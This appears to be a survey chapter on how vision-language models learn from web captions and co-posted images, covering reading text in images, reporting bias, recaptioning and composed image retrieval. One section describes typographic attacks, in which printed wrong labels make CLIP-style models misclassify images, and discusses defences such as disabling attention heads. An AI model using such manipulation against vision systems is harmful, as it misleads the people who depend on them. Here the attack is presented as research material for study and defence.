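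OpenCLIP, an open model trained on LAION-2B, responds more strongly to printed words than the CLIP model that filtered its data. When Lin and colleagues showed each model single words on a blank background, the average similarity between the picture and the typed word was 0.368 for OpenCLIP and 0.317 for CLIP. Filtering probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because OpenCLIP also had five times as many training pairs, and a model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered web pairs scored 0.338. Models evidently learn to read from ordinary web captions alone, and filtering probably strengthens the effect.

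Conceptual 12M, which was assembled with rules instead of CLIP scores, gives some further support. The recognition program found text in 37% of its images, and about 6% of its caption words appeared in the image, compared with 15% in LAION-2B. The two collections differ in other ways, so the filter doesn't explain the whole gap.

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues removed every image with detectable text and trained a model on 107 million of the remaining pairs. Its score for printed words fell to 0.163. Its ImageNet accuracy was 0.526, below CLIP's 0.633, but CLIP had almost four times as much data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap came from removing text.

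### When a written label overrides the object

A caption with the word "goose" may accompany a photograph of a goose or of a sign with "goose" written on it. Both the bird and the written word raise the pointwise mutual information between image and caption, so training rewards the model for giving the two pictures similar embeddings. Lin and colleagues cite 2021 work by Goh and others, who identified single units, or "neurons", in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name.

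The two cues can conflict. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which CLIP classifies a photograph of a cat as a goose because someone has added the word "Goose" to it. Researchers call this a *typographic attack*, although an ordinary shop sign could have the same effect. In *Dyslexify* (2025), Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues printed wrong labels on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, and the accuracy of five OpenCLIP models fell from 74–85% to 47–62%.

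The problem also affects later encoders and practical uses. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, notes that SigLIP, which some robot-control models use to process images, is still vulnerable. Hufe and colleagues tested a medical version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. Adding words to one set of images reduced its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%.

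The models in these tests divide an image into patches. Components called *attention heads* transfer information from the patches to a summary called the class token, which becomes the embedding. Hufe and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the class token after each layer to identify either the object or the printed word. Information about the object built up gradually, but the word became readable suddenly, in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifiers identified the word more than 99% of the time.

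To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues added words in a known position on 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention fell there. Most heads showed no special interest in the words, but a few attended to them strongly. Dyslexify, the repair method, goes through the heads in order of this score:

1. Stop the next head from writing to the class token.
2. Keep it switched off if accuracy on pictures with wrong labels improves, and otherwise restore it.
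3. Stop when accuracy on ordinary pictures has fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have failed to help.

This switched off between 8 and 29 heads per model, at most about a tenth of the total. Accuracy on the mislabelled ImageNet pictures rose by 17 to 22 points, and most scores on ordinary pictures changed by less than one point. In the lesion model, accuracy under attack recovered from 62.1% to 81.4%. Hufe and colleagues also adjusted how strongly the selected heads attended to the image. The written label's influence rose and fell with that attention, which is good evidence that these heads cause the error.

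The repair reduced the models' accuracy at recognising words by between 8 and 31 points, depending on the model and the length of the word list. A simpler defence, which uses a separate program to find the text and blur it, beat Dyslexify on the mislabelled ImageNet pictures for all five models, although it has to process every new image. Dyslexify also protects only the class token. Many systems that connect an encoder to a language model use the patches as well, and the words can still reach the language model through them.

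Liu and colleagues improved on this in November 2026 with a method that finds the reading heads without labelled pictures. They break each head's output into simpler features and look at which images activate each one. The images that activate a feature for a printed word have little in common except the word, whereas those that activate a feature for ducks resemble one another. On one set of photographs with handwritten wrong labels, average accuracy across five models was 45.6% without a repair, 63.7% with Dyslexify and 82.4% with the new method. Hufe and colleagues had reported 70.7% for Dyslexify using more data. The new method's advantage was smaller or absent on other test sets.

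Switching off the heads for every picture lowered the new method's accuracy on ordinary images by 1.0 point. A variant that does so only when a head is unusually active reduced the loss to 0.2 points, but it protected less well, and accuracy on the handwritten labels fell to 76.8%. These repairs change the finished network but not the training signal, so a new model trained on the same captions would presumably need them too.

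### Can a model learn to read without captions?

The evidence so far might suggest that image models learn to read from captions. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They trained a family of models, Web-SSL, on 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, a collection for training CLIP-style models, without the accompanying texts. The main version learns by giving matching representations to different views of the same picture. For comparison, they trained CLIP models of the same size on the same images with their captions.

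An image-only model has no text encoder, so researchers can't query it directly about which word an image contains. Fan and colleagues instead connected each frozen encoder to a language model, trained the language model and a small connecting network to answer questions about pictures, and compared the answers. They also used another model to filter the training images, keeping either those that contained text or only those with charts, tables or documents. Every encoder in the table below processed 2 billion training examples, so the smaller sets were repeated many times.

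| Training data | Charts (ChartQA) | Text recognition (OCRBench) | Text in photographs (TextVQA) | Documents (DocVQA) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP: all images, with captions | 32.8 | 32.9 | 52.6 | 26.0 | 36.1 |
| Image-only: all images | 23.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 19.0 | 26.8 |
| Image-only: the 50.3% with text | 31.4 | 27.3 | 51.3 | 23.0 | 33.2 |
| Image-only: the 1.3% with charts, tables or documents | 47.5 | 29.4 | 52.8 | 32.0 | 40.4 |

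When trained on the same images, CLIP, which also learned from captions, was clearly better at reading than the image-only model. Changing the selection of images was enough to remove CLIP's lead on average, though most of the gain came from charts and documents, and CLIP stayed ahead on OCRBench. A larger image-only model also closed the gap after seeing 8 billion examples from the unfiltered collection.

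Captions are therefore not necessary for a representation to contain readable text. But Fan and colleagues compared image-only models trained on the filtered images with a CLIP model trained on the unfiltered set. A CLIP model trained on the same charts and documents might have scored higher, so captions may still help when the images are well chosen. The language model also contributed to the scores, since its own training taught it to turn the encoder's features into words.

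The images seem to determine whether a model has letters to learn from, while the captions affect how much weight the letters get relative to the rest of the picture. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, training only on images with text severely reduced object recognition, but most of that loss disappeared when the captions didn't repeat the text. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, which used an image-only objective, training only on charts, tables and documents hardly changed the score for questions that depend on careful looking (56.2, against 56.4 with all images), and the score for general questions fell by about two points. An image-only objective doesn't reward a model for spelling out a caption, so the model is less likely to neglect the rest of the picture. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two studies used very different amounts of data and different tests.

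Captions also link pictures to names. Fan and colleagues list the lack of zero-shot classification as their models' main limitation. CLIP can name a goose because its training linked images to words, and the same training also linked the printed word "goose" to the bird.

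## What do captions leave out, and does scale supply it?

*Reporting bias* is people's tendency to leave out what is obvious or irrelevant to their purpose. *The World of an Octopus* (2021), a study of what language models learn about colour, cites a 2013 analysis by Gordon and Van Durme that measured this bias in text. A standard example is that "people murder" appears more often than "people breathe", so a program that learned only from word counts would rate murder as more common than breathing.

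In the earlier hashtag example, nobody used the tag "has four legs", so neither loss rewarded the model for learning that dogs have them. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, argue that image captions similarly leave out four kinds of information: where things are, how many there are, what is absent, and what happens before or after. They also argue that collecting more captions won't fill these gaps, because it doesn't change people's writing habits.

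### Why people omit these things

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that people in conversation follow shared maxims. They give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), claim only what they have grounds for (Quality), keep to what is relevant (Relevance), and avoid obscurity (Manner). Kamath and colleagues use these maxims to predict what caption writers will skip:

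- For a cat beside a dog, most people would write "a cat and a dog". "A cat left of a dog" gives more than the reader needs, and it is unclear whether "left" means the viewer's left or the dog's.
- "A group of cats" is easier to write than "six cats", and few readers need the exact number.
- Nobody captions the cat and dog "there are no parrots", because nobody was wondering about parrots.
- If a boy is throwing a ball, the writer won't add that the ball will fall afterwards. Readers know that already.

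The details worth including in a text can depend on the question it answers, whether or not anyone has stated that question. Linguists call this the *question under discussion*. If somebody has asked which of two animals is the new pet, "the one on the left" is a useful answer. Web captions rarely answer questions about position or number.

### How rare are they?

To test the prediction, Kamath and colleagues searched four collections of training text for keywords such as "left of", "before", "not" and the numbers from two to ten. Many matches were irrelevant, such as "right of way" or "jeans under $25", so they checked 100 matches by hand for each skill in each collection. They used the share of relevant matches to estimate how many captions describe something visible of that kind.

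| Training text | Main source | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | Alt text from the web | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO | Paid caption writers | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Academic datasets and text by GPT-4 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo | Academic datasets and paid annotators | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are open models that answer questions about pictures. The estimates are rough, partly because the keyword lists are short. The negation list contains only "not" and "n't", so it would miss "a cake without candles". But *Know "No" Better* (2025) separately counted negation terms in the smaller LAION-400M and found them in only 0.704% of captions, often with no connection to what the image showed (a photograph captioned "no dogs allowed" may well show a sign with a dog on it).

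Even 0.1% of 2 billion captions is about 2 million, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Kamath and colleagues give two further reasons why models learn little from these captions. The word "black", which occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions, refers to much the same colour on shoes and on a horse, whereas a scene "before a game" looks nothing like one "before an exam". Words such as "before" and "left of" also tend to add detail to captions that would identify the picture without them. If a caption mentions a mug to the left of a laptop, a contrastive model can usually find the right image from the mug and the laptop. Learning "left of" would help only if the same batch contained a similar picture with the objects the other way round.

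### How CLIP models score

Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing tests so that a model has to choose the right caption or number for each image. Human performance, estimated from pairs of expert annotators, was 100% on all four. The table gives the range of scores for five OpenCLIP models of different sizes, and the scores of two text-generating models from 2024.

| Test | Chance | OpenCLIP | Molmo 7B-D | OpenAI o1 |
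|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial: 412 photographs of two household objects, one on, under, left of or right of the other | 25% | 26.0–30.6% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Counting: 507 images with two to ten objects | 11.1% | 43.4–64.1% | 83.8% | 88.2% |
| Negation: 800 cropped objects, each with four captions of the form "a photo of a … that is not …" | 25% | 11.5–13.2% | 41.3% | 64.7% |
| Time: 200 images from before or after an event | 50% | 52.0–59.0% | 80.5% | 97.0% |

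The OpenCLIP models do worse than chance on negation because they ignore the word "not". Suppose a picture shows a round, brown, wooden table, and the captions are "not round", "not brown", "not wooden" and "not metal". Only the last is true, but a model that ignores "not" will choose one of the other three, because those attributes match the table. Kamath and colleagues found that each model's negation score was roughly 100 minus its score at recognising attributes, as we would expect if the models ignored "not". The counting scores are probably too high, because the counting images came from LAION, the collection that OpenCLIP was trained on.

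### Does scale help?

Kamath and colleagues then ran the tests on 32 OpenCLIP models. These differed in size, in the number of LAION pairs available (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion) and in how many examples they processed during training (3, 13 or 34 billion). For each test, they plotted the error against the computing power used, with both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a curve. On ImageNet, the error falls steeply as compute grows. The other tests gave different results:

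- On spatial relations, the error did not fall, and the curve fitted the points poorly.
- On counting, it fell, but matching people would take several orders of magnitude more compute.
- On negation, it fell very slightly and stayed at around 87%.
- On time, there was no improvement.

On the negation test, a model that ignores "not" scores lower as it gets better at recognising attributes, so the test could hide progress of other kinds. Still, none of the 32 models learned to use the word reliably. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that trends like these can break at much larger scales. All 32 models also learned from the same source by the same method, so the result applies only to scaling that method on that source. When LLaVA-1.5 grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters, its spatial accuracy rose from 37.6% to 61.7%, although its other scores barely changed.

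Earlier work on text gives a clearer case of scale helping. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found that large language models such as GPT-3 and PaLM matched human judgements of objects' typical colours much more closely than smaller models did. Scale probably helped because a banana's usual colour is a general fact, which a large model can piece together from indirect remarks elsewhere. But if a caption doesn't say whether the cup in a particular photograph is to the left of the laptop, no other text will reveal it.

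Captions in other languages might fill the gaps if their speakers mention different things. Kamath and colleagues tested an OpenCLIP model whose training data included foreign captions translated into English. It scored lower than a model of the same design trained on English captions on spatial relations (27.4% against 30.6%), counting (23.3% against 43.4%) and time (51.5% against 58.5%), and slightly higher on negation (15.5% against 11.5%). The comparison shows that adding translations did not fill the gaps. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages omit the same things, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They didn't count how often foreign captions mention positions or numbers, and the English model had the advantage of training on the source of the counting images.

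### What people write when somebody asks

If people leave these things out because they have no reason to mention them, instructions should change what they write. Kamath and colleagues had paid participants caption 100 COCO photographs under each of four sets of instructions. COCO's original instructions tell writers not to describe what might have happened in the past or future. The instructions for LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo (the caption collection made for Molmo) ask for counts and positions. Kamath and colleagues wrote the fourth set, which asks for all four kinds of information. Captions had to contain at least eight words, with no maximum length.

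| Share of captions with | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | Kamath and colleagues' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a spatial relation | 8% | 17% | 21% | 14% |
| a count | 23% | 38% | 43% | 39% |
| negation | 2% | 3% | 12% | 52% |
| a reference to before or after | 2% | 0% | 1% | 44% |

With 100 captions for each set of instructions, a gap of a few points means little, but the jumps from 2% to 52% and from 2% to 44% are far too large to be chance. The photographs were the same throughout, so the instructions must have caused the jumps. Asking for counts and positions barely changed how often captions mentioned time. When writers followed COCO's instructions but had to write at least 50 words, 10 of 50 captions mentioned a spatial relation and 25 a count, but none contained negation or referred to time.

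Kamath and colleagues could not afford to build a large training set this way, so they ran a small fine-tuning test on counting. They trained LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples, including 9,000 counting questions from the existing TallyQA dataset. Counting made up 39% of the mixture, the same share that their instructions had produced in captions. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. An equally large set of ordinary LLaVA data, with 6.9% counting, raised it only to 50.7%.

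The gap between the two trained models is about 19 of the 507 test images, so the effect is modest. The test also used questions about numbers rather than captions that happened to mention them. It supports the claim that more counting data improves counting, but doesn't show how much a model would gain from pretraining on captions written under better instructions.

### How do newer models do?

The newest models in the study date from 2024, and some had already nearly solved the spatial test. Newer models answer most simple spatial questions correctly. *SpatialThinker* (2025) reports that GPT-5 answered 94.5% of spatial-relation questions correctly on CV-Bench, another set of questions about pictures, up from 85.7% for GPT-4o. Counting scores rose less, from 65.9% to 68.3%.

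The format of a test affects scores a lot. Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 98.3% on Kamath and colleagues' version of the household-objects test (called What'sUp) but 73% on the version in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026). The newer Qwen3-VL-8B scored 88% on that second version. Models still do poorly on harder spatial tasks. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 50% on a task where people score about 79%.

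Counting has improved in easy scenes but not in difficult ones. *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) tested more than 20 models, and the largest Qwen3.5 model got 92.9% of ordinary counts right. On canvases densely packed with computer-drawn symbols, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with only 49.0% correct. It did worst of all the models when the object in the question wasn't in the picture, correctly answering zero 55.2% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Deng and colleagues suspect that training for detailed description makes some advanced models prone to reporting objects that aren't there, though they did not test this.

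Mirrors and windows make counting harder still. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses 546 photographs in which the number of visible shapes may differ from the number of real objects. In one, five cats are visible, but two are the same cat, seen directly and in a mirror. Each photograph comes with a group of about seven related questions for every kind of object. People answered all the questions in a group correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 13.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of 40 models, and 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Captions seldom specify which reflection belongs to which object, so reporting bias may contribute to the models' errors, but Lu and colleagues didn't examine training data.

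### What made the difference?

The developers of the strongest closed models don't publish their training data, so the best evidence comes from open ones. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes data built to supply much of what captions omit. In some counting examples the model gives a number directly, and in others it first marks each object with a box or a point. For spatial relations, the Qwen team used real scenes and artificial layouts with phrases such as "the cup to the left of the laptop", and for time, it made video descriptions with timestamps. *Molmo2* (2026), the successor to Molmo, also lists pointing data and purpose-made captions among its training sets. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) found that multimodal language models had smaller average counting errors than image generators, and gives their exposure to huge amounts of counting data as one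 reason.

This agrees with Kamath and colleagues' main claim, since developers deliberately added the missing information rather than waiting for it to emerge from more web captions. But other things changed besides the data. Deng and colleagues compared Qwen3.5 models with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Thinking raised counting accuracy by 10.6 to 15.4 percentage points at every model size they tried.

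Another possible explanation is CLIP's design. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) sets out geometric conditions that embeddings would have to meet to represent attributes, positions and negation properly, and argues that CLIP's shared space for images and texts cannot meet them all. If so, better captions alone would not be enough. Kamath and colleagues' fine-tuning test doesn't settle the question, because LLaVA passes image features to a language model instead of comparing one embedding with another. Qwen3-VL works similarly. Its image encoder started as SigLIP 2, which also learned from image-text pairs, so such encoders can evidently preserve a good deal of information about position. But the Qwen team trained the encoder further, and Qwen3-VL's success could be due as much to its language model as to the new data.

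### Can machines write the missing captions?

Asking people to caption billions of images would be far too expensive, so developers often have a model do it. In *recaptioning*, a vision-language model writes a new, usually longer description of each training image to replace or accompany the web text. OpenAI made the method well known in 2023 with its image generator DALL-E 3. According to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), recaptioning is now standard practice for image generators because alt text is short, noisy and more concerned with an image's context than with its visible content. Detailed captions give a generator more chances to connect each phrase with part of a picture.

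Developers have since refined the procedure. The captioner for Z-Image, a recent image generator, reads all the printed text in a picture before writing the caption. In effect, it produces parrot captions on purpose, and the survey credits this step with making Z-Image better at drawing words. *i1* (2026), an open recipe for training image generators, reports better results with several captions per image, especially when images are scarce. It also crops each image before captioning, because a caption of the full picture may describe objects that the crop leaves out.

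Recognition models can benefit as well. *Role-SynthCLIP* (Huangfu, Wang and Wang, 2025) notes that machine captions are often repetitive or shallow, and uses a model to describe each image from several points of view, such as a composition analyst's. A CLIP model trained on 1 million of the resulting pairs ranked the right match first for 64.1% of queries on COCO, 2.8 points more than the best earlier model trained on synthetic captions, which had used 5 million pairs. However, COCO's captions are plain descriptions of visible content, so this test favours models trained on similar text.

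Recaptioning can lose what only the web author knew. The Wikipedia caption mentioned earlier identifies the bananas in a grocery store as Cavendish, but a captioner that sees only the photograph would probably describe bunches of bananas. To keep that information, CapsFusion (2023) used a language model to merge the web text with a machine caption. The Qwen team now gives its captioner the original text along with the image, and has a separate collection of captions that name landmarks, foods, animals and other entities. Captioning specialist subjects also requires outside knowledge. *BioCAP* (2025), which trains models on pictures of living things, adds biological knowledge to the captioning process to keep descriptions specific and reduce invented details.

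Rewriting also changes the implicit objective, because the label now records what the captioner would mention rather than what a web author chose to mention. The captioner, in turn, learned mostly from text that people wrote. In LLaVA-1.5's data, the instructions to GPT-4 asked for counts and relative positions, and words for them did become more common. But Kamath and colleagues estimate that only about half of the captions with a number described a visible count, compared with nearly all of those in COCO. Many of the errors were false statements, such as "left of" for an object on the right. A captioner that counts badly puts wrong counts in the next model's training labels, although captioners that can now handle simple scenes should make fewer such mistakes.

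Negation is an example of an omission that can survive when captions are rewritten. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven image generators matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup", and nine did worse on the negative versions. For colours, average accuracy fell from 85.0% on positive prompts to 31.3% on negative ones. Across all prompts, 41.5% of the failures showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out. Z-Image-Turbo belongs to a model family with an elaborate captioner, but it satisfied 63.7% of single positive statements and only 31.4% of single negative ones. The benchmark doesn't isolate the cause, but Elfatairy and colleagues expect real improvement to require training data that contains negation.

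Producing such data requires choosing which absences to mention, since every picture lacks almost everything. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding* that noting the absence of a basketball is usually correct but trivial, so they narrowed the task to safety. GPT-4o listed what was missing from each of about 12,000 images, other models turned the lists into captions, and people removed the errors. One caption for an image of a man using an angle grinder states that the tool has no guard, he wears no face shield and there is no fire extinguisher nearby.

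## What do images posted together teach?

The only label on a pair of images is that they share a web page. The pair may show one object from two angles, a hotel and its lobby, or things as different as the camera and charger mentioned earlier.

Suppose a trainer treats every such pair as "similar" and uses contrastive training, so that scores approach pointwise mutual information (PMI). Imagine a million pages, 100 of which show a particular camera:

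| Other image | On the 100 camera pages | On all 1,000,000 pages | PMI with the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same camera from behind | 20 | 50 | 8.3 |
| Its charger | 20 | 50 | 8.3 |
| An advertisement for memory cards | 30 | 3,000 | 4.6 |
| An advertisement that runs everywhere | 30 | 300,000 | 0 |

The model would rank the charger and the second view of the camera equally, so someone searching with a photograph of the camera would get a mixture of both. Without any filter, the model would not link the camera to an advertisement that runs everywhere, but it would link the camera to one aimed at photographers. If the same network encodes both images, the score is the same in both directions, so the model cannot distinguish "the charger for this camera" from "the camera for this charger".

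### How MagicLens turns a shared page into an instruction

MagicLens, an image-search model from Google DeepMind and Ohio State University, deals with this ambiguity by adding a sentence that states the relation. Each training example is a *triplet*: a query image, an instruction and a target image. Zhang and colleagues built the triplets in six steps:

1. They grouped the images in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by page address.
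2. They applied the filters described earlier, for advertisements, duplicates and small images. When two pages had 80% of their images in common, they dropped one page.
3. They collected each image's alt text and added about 25 labels from a Google recognition service and a caption from PaLI, a vision-language model.
4. They used CLIP to measure how alike two images looked and how alike their captions were, and dropped pairs that scored low on both. The target also needed a label that fitted it but not the query image.
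5. They kept at most three pairs per page, so that large galleries would not dominate.
6. They had a language model, PaLM 2, write an instruction that leads from one image to the other, such as "find a charger for it".

This produced 36.7 million triplets. The fourth step probably loses some real connections. For example, a biography might show a novelist and her childhood home, but the two pictures may not look alike or have similar captions.

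### Why the query image is a wrong answer

MagicLens encodes the query image and instruction together as one embedding, and the target image as another. Its loss for example i is

Lᵢ = −ln [ exp s(qᵢ, tᵢ) / Σⱼ ( exp s(qᵢ, tⱼ) + exp s(qᵢ, uⱼ) ) ]

- qᵢ is the embedding of query image i with its instruction.
- tⱼ is the embedding of target image j with an empty text.
- uⱼ is the embedding of query image j with an empty text.
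- s is the similarity of two embeddings divided by the temperature.
- The sum over j covers all 2,048 examples in the batch.

Without the uⱼ terms, this would be half of CLIP's loss, with an image and instruction in place of the image alone. Paired images often look alike, so a model trained without these terms could do fairly well by ignoring the instruction and looking for anything close to the query image. The uⱼ terms block this shortcut by putting the query image itself among the wrong answers. Because it is the closest match of all, the model has to use the instruction to move away from it.

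When Zhang and colleagues left these terms out, the model often ranked the query image first, whatever the instruction was. On CIRR, a test with everyday photographs, the share of searches that ranked the right image first fell from 31.6% to 1.6%. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the same with different data in *MegaPairs*, where adding the query image as a wrong answer raised the CIRR score from 0.2% to 32.1%. A model's accuracy can therefore depend as much on which mismatches it trains on as on which pairs.

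### How well does it search?

The main test, CIRCO, has 800 queries and about 123,000 photographs, with several correct answers per query. Its score, mAP@5, has a maximum of 100 and depends on how many correct images are among the first five results and how high they rank.

| Model | Image encoder | CIRCO (mAP@5) |
|---|---|---|
| LinCIR, which turns the query image into a made-up word and adds it to the text | CLIP-L | 12.6 |
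| CIReVL, which captions the image and has ChatGPT edit the caption | CLIP-L | 18.6 |
| MagicLens | CLIP-L | 29.6 |
| MagicLens | CoCa-L | 34.1 |

Part of the gap between 12.6 and 34.1 comes from the stronger CoCa encoder, but MagicLens still leads by 17 points when both models use CLIP-L. Zhang and colleagues chose the final version of the model by its results on validation questions from CIRCO and CIRR, which may raise its scores on those two benchmarks a little. MagicLens did less well on clothes. A LinCIR model with a much larger encoder found the right garment among its first ten results 45.1% of the time, compared with 38.0% for the best MagicLens model.

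MagicLens can also match sketches to photographs, a task that Zhang and colleagues did not build it for. Given the fixed instruction "find a natural image of it", it scored 70.2 on the TU-Berlin sketch collection. The best earlier system had scored 56.9 after training on sketches from that collection.

For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues wrote instructions for 150 images and searched 1.4 million pictures that the model had not seen. Three people compared the top results of MagicLens and LinCIR. When the instruction asked for one visible change, such as a different colour, MagicLens won 50.7% of comparisons and LinCIR 41.3%, a small difference for 50 queries. When the target didn't need to resemble the query at all, MagicLens won 80.0% and LinCIR 4.7%. One such query combined a photograph of the Burj Al Arab hotel with a request for other attractions in the country, and MagicLens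 returned Dubai's Palm Islands. These results are the best evidence that models learn relations other than visual likeness from images on the same page.

Training on more than 1 million triplets helped only a little. A smaller MagicLens model scored 29.7 on CIRCO with 1 million triplets and 30.8 with all 36.7 million.

### Whose relation is it?

PaLM 2 received the website's title and each image's alt text, labels and caption, but not the images themselves. The prompt included a warning that the labels and captions might be wrong, and an instruction to give one general similarity and all the differences that only the target has.

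One example in the prompt comes from a site that shows custom drawings of cars. The query image is a drawing of a Porsche Cayman, the target is a drawing of a blue 1972 Porsche 911, and the instruction is "Porsche 911 in blue shown in the same illustrative way". The site's owner presumably put the drawings together as examples of the business's work. The instruction omits that reason and describes a contrast the owner may never have thought about. The description is still true of the two images, which may be enough for a search engine. But a trainer who wanted to find out why people group pictures would mostly learn what the prompt asked for.

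Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on 1 million triplets of three kinds, which helps separate the value of the pairs from that of the wording. The synthetic pairs came from InstructPix2Pix, an earlier project that used an image generator to make before-and-after pictures.

| Pairs | Instructions | CIRCO | Same object in another style (DTIN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Mostly formulaic | 13.6 | 30.2 |
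| From shared pages | Filled-in templates | 25.1 | 23.1 |
| From shared pages | Freely written by PaLM 2 | 29.7 | 43.7 |

On CIRCO, most of the improvement came from the web pairs. On DTIN, where a model might be given a photograph of a horse and asked for a cartoon horse, web pairs did worse than synthetic pairs when their instructions followed a template, and better when the instructions were freely worded. The synthetic pairs' instructions often mention paintings and photographs, which may have helped on that test. PaLM 2, which wrote the instructions for the web pairs, therefore contributed a lot, and on some tasks it contributed more than the page authors who posted the images together.

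### Do the images need to share a page?

Zhou and colleagues argue that shared pages are a poor source of image pairs. Few pages have several images, many of those images are unrelated or nearly identical, and the rest often show one object from different angles. MegaPairs instead takes 20 million captioned images and looks for pairs that are similar in what they show, in visual pattern, or in their captions. A vision-language model then describes what the two images share and how they differ, and a language model turns the description into instructions.

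A base-size CLIP encoder did better on four benchmarks when trained on 500,000 MegaPairs examples than on all 36.7 million MagicLens triplets. Some of the improvement came from *hard negatives*, which are wrong answers chosen to be plausible. But even without them, a model trained on 1 million MegaPairs examples scored 29.7 on CIRCO, compared with 23.1 for MagicLens. The two projects also combined image and text differently, and only MegaPairs used an annotator with access to the images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairing images from the same page. It does show that a model can do well on these benchmarks without such pairs.

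The benchmarks may favour MegaPairs, though. Zhang and colleagues point out that the benchmarks' makers first collected images that looked alike and then wrote instructions to connect them, which is close to how MegaPairs works. A search for similar images would rarely pair a camera with its charger, but matching captions might. When Zhou and colleagues tried each of the three methods alone, pairs chosen by caption gave the best CIRCO score. Settling the question would require comparing the two kinds of pairs on queries like the one about Dubai.

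Zhou and colleagues also report that MagicLens did worse than ordinary CLIP across 36 datasets, averaging 27.8% against CLIP's 37.8%. The datasets include classification, questions about pictures and locating objects, so learning to find a different but related image evidently doesn't make a model better at everything.

More recent projects specify the relation in other ways. In *Multimodal Representation Learning Conditioned on Semantic Relations* (2025), two items count as a true pair only under a named relation, so an item can have different partners under different relations. *Relational Visual Similarity* (2025) uses 532 hand-collected groups of images, each with a shared idea that doesn't depend on appearance, such as strawberries that form a heart and walnuts that form a brain. It uses groups because a single picture doesn't show which details matter. *Preserve-and-Compose Training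 for Composed Image Retrieval* (2026) uses no target images. Each of its 856,089 examples combines an image with an instruction and a caption of the desired result.

### Collections and whole documents

People also put images together in collections. Mukuta, Kimura and colleagues (2018), in *Weakly Supervised Collective Feature Learning from Curated Media*, used boards from Pinterest, a site where members "pin" pictures under titles such as "Gadgets for Lazy People". They assumed that the pictures on a board share a concept, and that boards with pictures in common have related concepts. Their data form a graph of 65,000 boards and 8.2 million pins, in which a link means that a picture is on a board. The model scores a possible link between image i and board c as

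score(i, c) = zᵢᵀ W z_c + xᵢᵀ V y_c + bᵢ + b_c

Here xᵢ describes the picture and y_c describes the board's title. The terms zᵢ and z_c are lists of numbers learned from the pattern of links, W and V are tables of weights, and the b terms adjust for individual images and boards. Training makes a picture score higher with boards that contain it than with boards that don't. The picture's scores across all the boards can then serve as its new representation.

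A missing link is weak evidence, because two people may both collect blue Ferraris without having a picture in common. Mukuta and colleagues therefore treat missing links as unknown rather than wrong. Existing links are less independent than they look, since about 82% of the pins were copies of other pins and two boards may overlap because one member copied from another.

A document with several images and many sentences poses a similar problem, since its author rarely marks which sentence goes with which image. Hessel and colleagues trained a model to score a set of images and a set of sentences higher when both came from the same document than when they came from different ones. In one version, the model links each sentence to at most one image and chooses the links with the highest total similarity. The training data doesn't label the individual links, but the model's similarity scores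 can be used to predict them.

| Documents | Most confident link correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Captioned COCO photographs, mixed at random | 91.0% | 5.0% |
| Photographs from one Flickr album, captioned separately | 70.5% | 19.5% |
| Recipes posted online | 47.3% | 17.8% |
| Do-it-yourself projects on Reddit | 22.5% | 6.3% |

The model found real links in every case, but it did much better on artificial documents than on those people had written for their own purposes. Among the artificial documents, those with less varied images and sentences were harder. If every picture in an album shows the same wedding, knowing that a sentence belongs to the album doesn't help much in choosing its picture. Among the recipes and projects, variety explained only 1–2% of the differences in difficulty, and subject matter explained more.

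### Figures that contain a task and its answer

Figures in computer vision papers often show a photograph beside the result of some operation on it, such as a black-and-white mask that marks the main object, so that readers can compare the two. *Visual Prompting via Image Inpainting* (Bar, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2022) collected 88,645 such figures and trained a model to fill in hidden patches. The model had no information about which part of a figure was the input and which was the result.

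They then gave the model a two-by-two grid with a photograph and its mask in the top row, a new photograph at the bottom left, and a blank at the bottom right. To fill the blank sensibly, the model had to work out the operation from the top row. The table gives average overlap with the correct region, where 100 is perfect.

| Model | Marking the object's outline | Boxing the object |
|---|---|---|
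| Copying the example's answer | 14.9 | 12.8 |
| Trained on ImageNet photographs | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Trained on figures | 27.2 | 25.0 |
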